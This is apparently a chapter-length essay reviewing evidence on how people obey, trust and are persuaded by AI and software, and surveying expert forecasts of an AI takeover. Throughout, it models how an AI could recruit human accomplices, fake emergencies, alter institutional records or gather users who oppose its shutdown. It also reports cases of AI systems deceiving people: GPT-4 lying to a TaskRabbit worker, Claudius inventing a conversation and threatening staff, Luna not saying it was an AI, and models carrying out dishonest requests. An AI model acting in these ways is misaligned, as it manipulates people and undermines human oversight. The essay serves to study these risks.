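*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, by Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016), reports the experiment that people most often cite as proof of blind trust in machines. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the procedure. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room. For some, it first went to the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had come in through, which had exit signs.

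The researchers recruited 42 people in all. In the main comparison, everyone followed the robot, including those who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. People questioned it only in extra trials where it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Following the robot was less foolish than it sounds, because a guide robot might well lead people to a nearer exit. Unlike Milgram's volunteers, these people also didn't have to hurt anyone or give anything up. Urgency seems to have mattered a lot, because in computer simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. So the experiment is quite good evidence that people stop checking when they're frightened, but poor evidence that they will do whatever a machine says. An AI might therefore announce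 an emergency, real or not, to get people to act without checking.

### Rules from ChatGPT

People controlled the robots in these studies. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested how people respond to a rule from a language model. The 977 participants, Americans recruited online, each saw 20 ten-cent coins on a screen. One coin vanished every second until the participant pressed a stop button and kept the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen turned into a plus. This took 12 seconds, so following the rule cost $1.20 out of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

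The researchers told about half of the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and told the rest that an ordinary user of the recruitment site had chosen it. In each group 313 people followed the rule (64.3% of the first group and 63.9% of the second). Participants said they felt much less close to ChatGPT than to another user (3.9 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale), but this made no difference to the overall rate of rule-following.

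This result seems to reflect a general habit of following rules more than any special power of ChatGPT. Earlier experiments of this type, with human rule-setters, found rates of rule-following between about 51% and 65%. The participants never talked to ChatGPT, and they saw the rule on a page that researchers had built, which may have been enough to make it look official. But the result is relevant to the objection that nobody has to do what a machine tells them, because the participants knew they didn't have to follow the rule and almost two-thirds of them paid to follow it anyway. The result doesn't show whether they would pay $1,200 to do so.

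Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people moral dilemmas of the kind in which a person can sacrifice one life to save several. Before answering, some participants heard four actors on a video call agree on an unpopular choice. Others heard a synthetic voice, presented as an AI, make the same choice, either without explanation or with a sentence or two of moral philosophy. The AI voice that gave reasons influenced people almost as much as the actors did, and considerably more than the one that gave none. The recordings could not respond to what participants thought, so a model that could answer objections might well be more persuasive. However, participants only had to answer a hypothetical question aloud, which is about the least demanding form of compliance.

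### When people overrule a better adviser

By contrast, the owner of a capable AI usually receives no orders, only advice they can accept or reject. Two well-known lines of research seem to contradict each other about how people respond to such advice.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked people to forecast things such as how well business students would do, and let them choose whether to bet on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model at work, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite and called it algorithm appreciation. Their measure is called weight on advice:

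*weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)*

If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, is advised that he weighs 170, and changes the guess to 159, the guess has moved 45% of the way toward the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.45. In one of their experiments, people gave advice an average weight of about 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 0.30 when they thought the same number came from other people.

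The difference is partly due to experience, since Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and most of Logg's hadn't. National security professionals in Logg's research gave less weight to advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. In a later study, which *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) lists among its recommended readings, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people will overcome their aversion and use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its answers, even slightly. An owner could easily mistake such small changes for control. For example, a chief executive who cuts each of the AI's proposals by 2% may feel in charge of a company that the AI is largely running.

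*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

Overruling a system helps only if people can tell when it is wrong, and they mostly can't. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people who overrode an AI that was right 75% of the time were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Someone overriding it at random would override three right answers for every wrong one, so the participants' judgment added little, if anything. Changing how the AI presented its advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

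People seem to do better in teams at something they know well. The quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) missed 3.9% of the chances to let an AI correct them, and they gave up a right answer because of an AI 1.7% of the time. But when one AI agreed with their wrong answer, they failed to take the correction in 64.5% of cases. This is a problem for using a second AI to check the first, because the second may confirm what the user already believes. The strongest teams tended to trust the AIs too little and the weakest too much.

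People defer to machines most when they consult a chatbot about a puzzle they find hard. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they ran three experiments with more than 1,300 people, who could consult a chatbot. The researchers had set it up to give some wrong answers. In the first experiment, PsyPost reports, people who opened the chat followed its correct advice more than 90% of the time and its incorrect advice about 80% of the time. They answered 71% of the questions correctly when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong, compared with 46% for people without it.

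If the chatbot is right in a share *q* of cases, a person with access to it scores 71*q* + 31(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than the 46 scored without it whenever *q* is above 37.5%. So even this rather thoughtless way of using a chatbot raises scores on average unless the chatbot is very inaccurate, and people have little reason to give it up as systems improve. But because they follow bad advice almost as readily as good, a system that is right 99 times could deceive them the hundredth time.

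In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to an AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have abandoned correct answers they would have given on their own. Paying them for accuracy made them consult the AI less and override it more often, but they still deferred to it a good deal. The payments were small, and an owner with a fortune at stake would presumably check the AI's advice more carefully, if there was a way to check it.

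Researchers still know little about how trust develops over months of conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that most experiments use fixed formats, such as a yes-or-no cue or a written explanation. Free conversation gives people more clues about an adviser's competence, but also more exposure to its charm.

### Moving opinions

Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a topic online for a few minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and politics. GPT-4 with those facts had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of moving the participant towards its side. If the two would otherwise be level, GPT-4 would come out ahead about 64% of the time. Without the personal facts,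 GPT-4 did about as well as people. Participants debating GPT-4 correctly identified it as an AI about three-quarters of the time, so its success didn't depend on passing for human. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the debate, so the study doesn't show whether anyone still held the new view a week later.

In a much bigger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring the argument to personal facts about each person hardly helped, adding less than one point on a 100-point scale of agreement. The most persuasive set-up the researchers could build moved people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. In the conversations they followed up, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained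 after a month.

They also measured what makes a model persuasive. Using ten times as much computing in training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. If that trend continued, a model trained with a thousand times as much computing would gain only 4.8 points. Training a model specifically to persuade worked better, raising its effect by up to 51%, and the right instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most effective technique was to present many facts and figures, but as the models became more persuasive, they also became less accurate. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

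Opinions about a presidential candidate are harder to change than opinions about policy. Before the American election of 2024, Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. Belief in conspiracy theories was easier to change. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) found that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in a conspiracy theory they believed by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. The model was arguing for the truth, so this is not evidence that it could have talked the same people into a false belief.

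Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing whether a model can persuade people against their own interest. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, 1,242 people took a quiz for money while a persuader argued for a particular answer, sometimes the right one and sometimes a wrong one. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. Quiz-takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuader's answer 59.9% of the time. When the persuaders argued for wrong answers, Claude lowered accuracy by about 15 points and the humans by about 8.

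This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at this sort of persuasion. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants offered a bonus, not trained con artists, and people had little to lose by answering a quiz question wrongly. The questions had two possible answers, so people would often have chosen the one the persuader wanted even if they had ignored the persuader. Claude's advantage also shrank as the quiz went on, which suggests that people were learning to discount what it said.

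### Cheating on advice and by proxy

To recruit a helper for something illegal, an AI would have to influence their behavior as well as their opinions. Researchers usually study dishonesty by having participants roll a die in private and report the number, with higher numbers earning more money. They can't prove that any individual lied, but they can tell from the average of the reports how much lying went on.

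In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Margarita Leib and colleagues (2024) gave people written advice before they reported a result that determined their pay. Advice to lie increased lying equally whether an early language model or a human had written it, and telling people the source made no difference. Advice to be honest didn't make people more honest, whoever wrote it. Many people seem to have wanted the money and been looking for an excuse to lie, which they accepted as readily from a machine as from a person.

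In *When Humans Obey AI*, a chatbot running on GPT-4o played the experimenter and instructed people to cheat in a die-roll task. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about obedience to AI cheated more. They also tended to have darker personality traits and to think less critically when using AI. The experiment therefore helps identify who would follow such an instruction, but it doesn't measure how many honest people the instruction leads to cheat. The former might be more useful to an AI looking for accomplices.

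*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people give machines instructions rather than take them. It covers 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, in which participants could have a machine report die rolls for them. Vaguer instructions made it easier to cheat without telling a lie. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the numbers themselves, and about 75% were when they had to write explicit rules for the machine. When they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit, between 12% and 16% were honest.

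Köbis and colleagues also tested whether people and language models would carry out an openly dishonest request. Most people refused, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models usually complied. This is a small-scale version of the danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, in which a plotter replaces staff who might refuse orders with machines that obey. Supervision may also fail, because an owner who tells a system to pursue profit and doesn't ask questions may end up protecting it from investigators when it misbehaves, since an honest account would incriminate the owner too.

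### From ten cents to a crime

Most of these experiments involved trivial requests, like renaming files or giving up $1.20. But in a 1966 experiment, a stranger who claimed to be a doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose on a drug's label. The drug was a harmless fake. Hospital rules forbade taking such orders by phone, yet 21 of the 22 set out to give it before an observer stopped them. The nurses could not see the caller or check any credentials, and the caller had no power over them. Current software can imitate a voice on the telephone, so it could make a similar call.

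In 1977, two other researchers ran a similar experiment, but used a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. Together with the version in which Milgram's volunteers saw two others refuse, this suggests that obedience depends heavily on isolation. People who know their job and can consult colleagues are much harder to order about. Those most likely to obey an AI would be people who work alone, follow unfamiliar procedures and are used to instructions from someone they never meet, as many jobs require.

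Averages are also a poor guide to how many people would do something extreme. If a model asked 500 volunteers to commit a serious crime and all of them refused, a statistician could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 500 people would agree. In a population of a million, that limit would still allow up to about 6,000 recruits. A model that needed 20 helpers could find them even if the share of people willing to help were far too small for an experiment of ordinary size to detect. However, if it asked everyone instead of choosing whom to ask, it would annoy or alarm the people who refused.

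The models in the persuasion studies, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations behind the systems of December 2026, and a superintelligence would be further ahead still. In Hackenburg's data, persuasiveness rose slowly with extra computing, which is a reason to doubt that persuasion will improve as fast as hacking has. But that trend comes from single conversations about politics with strangers, and an AI that had worked with someone for two years would have other ways to influence them, including its record of being right.

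Hardly any of these studies measured whether the people who refused would warn anyone, although in the earlier example of a plan needing 20 people, that mattered more than how many agreed. According to Milgram's notes, none of the people who refused to give the last shocks insisted that the experiment be stopped or went next door without permission to check on the learner. They may have assumed that Yale knew what it was doing, and someone who refused an odd request from a company's AI might assume the same about the company.

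## Observations of people taking direction from software

Millions of people already take orders from software for a living. Ride-hailing drivers and delivery couriers, such as those working for Uber and Deliveroo, can work for months without speaking to a manager. An app offers each job, sets the price, and may lock out anyone who turns down too much work. These workers rely on the income to pay their rent, so they have more at stake than volunteers in obedience experiments, who give up an hour or a dollar.

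### Drivers and couriers

When a passenger asks for a ride, Uber's software picks a nearby driver, who has about 15 seconds to accept. Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark studied Uber drivers for nine months for *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016). They found that drivers generally had to accept without knowing where the passenger was going, so they couldn't avoid trips that would lose them money. Uber supervised drivers largely through passengers' ratings, and a driver whose average fell below about 4.6 out of 5 could lose access to the app.

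In a case that the UK Supreme Court decided in 2021, judges described how Uber's app penalised London drivers for refusing trips. A driver who declined or cancelled too many received a series of warnings, and if nothing changed, the app locked the driver out for ten minutes. The penalty was mild, but the app could impose it without a manager having to confront the driver. The court treated the app as Uber's way of giving orders and ruled that the drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage, partly because Uber controlled them so closely.

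In Italy, Deliveroo ranked its riders by reliability and let the highest-ranked book their shifts first. Riders who missed a booked shift dropped in the ranking even if they were ill or on strike. A court in Bologna ruled this discriminatory at the end of 2020.

Deadlines can get people to do things that a direct order wouldn't. The Chinese magazine *Renwu* reported in 2020 that the maximum time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders ran red lights and rode against the traffic because lateness cost them money. No app told them to break the law, and most would presumably have ignored such an instruction. After a public outcry, the two biggest companies loosened their deadlines slightly.

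Workers also learn to manipulate the software. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers for *Working with Machines* (2015). Some said that when they wanted a break without losing an hourly bonus, they parked among other drivers' cars, where the app was unlikely to pick them. Other drivers, as Elkus mentions, worked together to raise prices. Lindsey Cameron studied ride-hailing drivers for seven years for *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024). Some followed the app's suggestions and some manipulated it, but both groups came to see themselves as skilled operators and put effort into the work. The tricks seem to have made the job more bearable, which benefited the companies.

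Riders did better when they refused together. In August 2016, Deliveroo told some of its London riders that it would replace their hourly pay with £3.75 per delivery. They stopped work for about a week, and the company let existing riders keep their old terms. Callum Cant, a former rider, describes in *Riding for Deliveroo* (2019) how the app helped riders organise by sending them to wait in the same places, where they got talking. Software designed to prevent strikes could easily keep riders apart.

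### The Post Office and its computer

Horizon was an ordinary accounting system, not an AI. Fujitsu built it, and the British Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most of the branches, had contracts that generally made them cover any shortfall in their accounts. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, concluded in its *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) that bugs sometimes made the software show illusory losses.

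Many subpostmasters paid the supposedly missing money out of their savings. Others adjusted their accounts to make them balance, and the Post Office prosecuted them for false accounting or theft. Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Williams saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a direct result. The Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* lists 64 convictions as quashed and 35 as not quashed, out of 100 Scottish cases that might have fallen under a law quashing Horizon convictions.

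Correcting the injustice took longer than the prosecutions had. A timeline in Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* dates the start of Alan Bates's campaign to about 2003. He and other subpostmasters won in the High Court in 2019, and courts quashed the first convictions in 2020. SBS's *Report lays bare suffering from UK Post Office scandal* recounts that most victims had to wait until 2024, when the government introduced legislation to reverse the convictions. By then a television drama had made the case famous.

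The Horizon scandal lasted so long mainly because of how people had arranged things around the computer. The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, although it was the supposed victim and was collecting the money. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could have provided that evidence. Helpline staff told many subpostmasters who rang that nobody else had the problem. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting so that prosecutors would drop a charge of theft. Williams is satisfied that a number of employees at both organisations knew Horizon could show false losses, and every conviction made this more embarrassing and expensive to admit.

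Horizon, which had no aims of its own, displayed a wrong number, and investigators, lawyers and judges acted on it. The subpostmasters had the best reason to doubt the number because they had counted the cash themselves. Whether or not they believed the computer, they paid because the Post Office could close their business and prosecute them.

An AI with aims might therefore gain more by altering a trusted institution's records than by giving orders. It would still depend on the institution refusing to check the records, as the Post Office refused to do for about twenty years when no AI was involved.

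### AI agents as employers

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot, but solved the puzzle after GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, so GPT-4 did not recruit the worker independently.

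Two years later, Anthropic let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, restocked the fridge when Claudius asked. The customers, who worked for Anthropic, were much less cooperative and talked Claudius into discounts and free goods. They also bought tungsten cubes from it for less than it had paid. Claudius once invented a conversation with an Andon employee who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find somebody else to restock the shop, which it couldn't do because its email tool couldn't send real emails.

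Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models ran the shop better but still had little authority over people. After hearing about shoplifting, Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, offered a staff member $10 an hour to act as a guard. It backed down when someone else pointed out that it had no power to hire anyone and that the pay was below California's minimum wage. Staff also convinced it that a colleague, Mihir, had been elected the shop's chief executive, and the people supervising the project had to take back control.

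In 2026, Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of people with real jobs. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run it. Luna advertised for staff and interviewed them. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that one applicant, Felix Johnson, asked whether he would speak to a human at any point in the process. Luna told him no, and he took the job. Other applicants may not have known that an AI was interviewing them, because Luna didn't always tell them unless they asked. It said that mentioning this in the advertisement would deter good candidates.

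Johnson took less of a risk than it might seem, because Andon Labs legally employs the staff, guarantees their pay, and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. This arrangement mattered in August, when a worker lost their job after being late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Luna recommended dismissal only after people at Andon Labs asked it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Humans then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

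Luna, an AI that manages a shop, has been a very lenient boss. It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. In Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, employee Kaia Rivera said she had to "boss the boss" because it forgot things. The strictest obedience in the shop came when Luna was offline. The Next Web reports that two visitors tried to buy something, but the employee on duty couldn't accept any payment because nobody had authorised it. The visitors then spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email.

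Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona handles hiring and supplies while human baristas make the coffee (Daily Sabah, *Meet Mona*). Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The baristas said they couldn't cook them, and when Mona suggested a high-speed oven, they replied that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that they later put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame", where customers could see them. Swedish labour inspectors checked the café and passed it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

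These workers could laugh at their AI manager because a human company oversaw it and read its messages. The experiments are weak evidence of how people would treat an AI that controlled their pay and that nobody could overrule. The AI managers were also clumsy, and staff who correct an obviously bad order may find it harder to argue with a manager that is usually right.

### Work for strangers

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people without a company like Andon Labs in between. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles, but there are far fewer jobs. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 jobs publicly listed on one day in February. The jobs offered 12,049 places, paying a median of $25 each. People had sent 50,953 applications, and employers appear to have filled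 about 300 places, or one for every 170 applications.

Many of the employers are probably human. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 jobs from May, of which the platforms attributed 676 to humans and 72 to agents or bots. But these labels are unreliable. In February, 99 of the 303 jobs had come through channels intended for software, and the site had labelled the employer "human" in all 99. People can use those channels too, so the true share of AI employers is unknown, and workers had no reliable way to tell whether an employer was human.

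Nearly half the jobs YeckehZaare examined involved doing something in the physical world, and 31% required workers to prove their identity, so workers may have to identify themselves to an employer who has not done the same. Some of the best-known jobs were publicity stunts. A man in Tokyo held a sign saying an AI had hired him, and a man in Mexico released a captive lobster into the sea. Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni* reports that humans supervised the lobster's release and that the man said nobody had paid him for two days' work.

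The journalist Reece Rogers also earned nothing in two days on the site. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that an agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours, which put him off. He then agreed to put up flyers for 50 cents each, but they weren't ready when he arrived.

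So plenty of people will apply to work for an unknown employer, at least for small and apparently harmless jobs. There is much less evidence about what they refuse, because both studies looked at what employers asked for, not what workers decided. In the earlier example of a plan that needs 20 people, the machine's chances depended on replacing those who said no. A market with 170 applications for every filled place could easily supply replacements. But most applicants probably wanted $25 for a job they could do in an afternoon, and they might well report a stranger request.

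The law offers little guidance about who is in charge. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so it can't be an employer in the ordinary sense. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that agents could commit physical crimes through the people they hire, who can drive cars and move objects for them. A court applying agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, might look for the human at the top of the chain, but this helps only if there is one and the court can find them.

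### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

Some people have defended a model that wasn't paying them. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default and removed most users' access to the old model. Users protested on social media with the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

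*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% were about depending on it for work. Many users also objected to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, although other people may have complained elsewhere.

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day by then, and that newer models had some of its warmth. That figure somewhat understates users' attachment, because most people used the free version and couldn't choose GPT-4o. Campaigners in the #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about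 losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users built imitations of the model before they lost it. OpenAI retired it on 13 February. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts from the campaign up to the end of March.

Users of other systems had already reacted in similar ways. Lai describes users of the companion app Replika who saw its removal of erotic role-play in 2023 as the death of their companion. When another app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services.

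*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regards this kind of attachment as a safety problem, because users may oppose a model's withdrawal. The campaign gives that worry some support. OpenAI gave way the first time, and a company is less likely to shut down a model if it expects to lose customers. But the campaigners kept the model available for only about six more months, and they did it by complaining to a company that still had full control of the model. A system that had hundreds of millions of users and set out to gain protectors might be harder to withdraw.

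### Willing servants

The biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that a superintelligence wouldn't need to enslave people because they already serve it. He makes this argument in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*. He imagines a fairly dim AI that wants human servants. It would avoid a fight by convincing people that it was serving them, then have them build power stations and chip factories, dig up rare minerals, carry phones that record them, and give it control of their weapons. Stock says that people already do much of this, and that many neglect their families to do it.

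He doesn't believe the doomsday stories, and he thinks an AI would have little reason to get rid of such useful servants. If it did want to, he suggests, it could wait a century until people relied on it for everything, then turn itself off.

Stock is right about what people are doing, but he leaves out that companies are telling them to do it. People who build data centres work for a technology company or its contractor, and would stop if they weren't paid. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar joke about wheat, for which people have cleared fields and carried water for thousands of years. Wheat can't use its position to demand anything, and present AI systems can't do much with theirs either, because the companies that own them can retire them, as OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

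A sceptic can say that in nearly every case here, people obeyed the organisation behind the software. Drivers obey Uber, subpostmasters obeyed the Post Office and the courts, and Luna's staff work for Andon Labs. In each case, people could withdraw the authority that made the software's output matter. People who knew they were dealing with a machine, and had no employer or court to fear, often ignored or mocked it. Anthropic's staff spent months tricking Claudius, and the Philadelphia police website marked Claude's false tip as spam.

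The same cases also show that people readily follow software when it carries an institution's authority, when it pays them, or when they can't tell who is asking. None of this requires respect for machines, so a superintelligence could benefit from all three without persuading anyone that it ought to rule. It would still have to acquire the authority or the money, and people could take either back if they noticed in time, though with Horizon that took more than two decades.

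Authority is hardest to take back from a machine when nobody realises the machine has it. According to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen suggested some forty years ago that a company could lose all its humans without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. Its workers would still receive their wages and instructions, and would have no particular reason to stop. On paper, the company would still need a human owner or director, who could shut it down but might be happy to sign the documents and collect the dividends.

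## Surveys and forecasts of an AI takeover

Pollsters and researchers have asked AI experts, professional forecasters and the public how likely AI is to destroy humanity or take control from it. Individual answers range from about 0.1% to well over 50%. Few of the questions are specifically about a takeover, which is different from extinction. An AI could rule everyone without killing anyone, and terrorists might use AI to cause extinction without the AI taking control of anything. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the dangers of people weaponising AI and of people losing control of it, and most estimates combine the two.

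### What AI researchers answer

The best-known survey, first published in 2024, comes from Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. About 15% of the people contacted took part. One version of the main question asked for the probability of future progress in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Such disempowerment is close to a takeover of the world.

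*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who saw this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some people gave very high answers. Results also depend heavily on who answers. The audience at the public event, a discussion of AI risk at Harvard, gave a median between 40% and 60% on a similar question.

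Another version asked how likely the same outcome was to happen because people couldn't control advanced AI. This narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, but 51% of those asked gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% for the broader question. Different people answered the two versions and the gap could be chance, but the narrower question should have drawn lower estimates. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

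The surveyed researchers were less convinced that AI would seek control. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, and the median respondent thought only one, taking actions to attain power, was less likely than not.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further round in 2024, with results to follow. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites the newest figures on extinction or extreme disempowerment, from an unnamed survey of December 2024. The median estimate was 10%, with a quarter of researchers at 1% or below and a quarter at 25% or above. If this survey and the one about a year earlier reached similar people, the median doubled between them, but the spread remained very wide.

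Some critics think researchers shouldn't ask for such numbers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the survey's wording promotes the idea of an existential threat. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint and uses an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It analyses 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024, with a response rate of 7.6%. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use.

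This corrects the impression that most AI researchers are very worried about extinction. It is consistent with the 5% median, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is certain to happen.

A more recent but much smaller poll by the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. With so few respondents, each figure could be off by about nine points even if the sample was representative. A "major risk" is also a much weaker claim than extinction.

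### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why the estimates differ so much. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the danger and 11 who were worried about it, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed, so their estimates don't represent experts in general.

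The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median sceptic initially gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median worried participant gave 25%. After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding probably didn't cause the remaining disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's case well.

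The sceptics and the worried participants both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how much resistance AI would then meet. The sceptics doubted that AI could easily kill everyone and had more faith in society's response. Some added that AI would need physical abilities as well as mental ones, or that a long list of awkward jobs would still require humans, much as Timothy B. Lee argues. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the worried participants.

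The two groups disagreed because they reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. But their forecasts for the next thousand years were similar. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery in that time.

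The institute also looked for questions, answerable before 2030, that would bring the groups' views closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Participants' own forecasts implied that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. But the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds more than theory would, and the break-ins of 2026 are closer to such a demonstration than anything they had seen in 2023.

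### Forecasts since 2025

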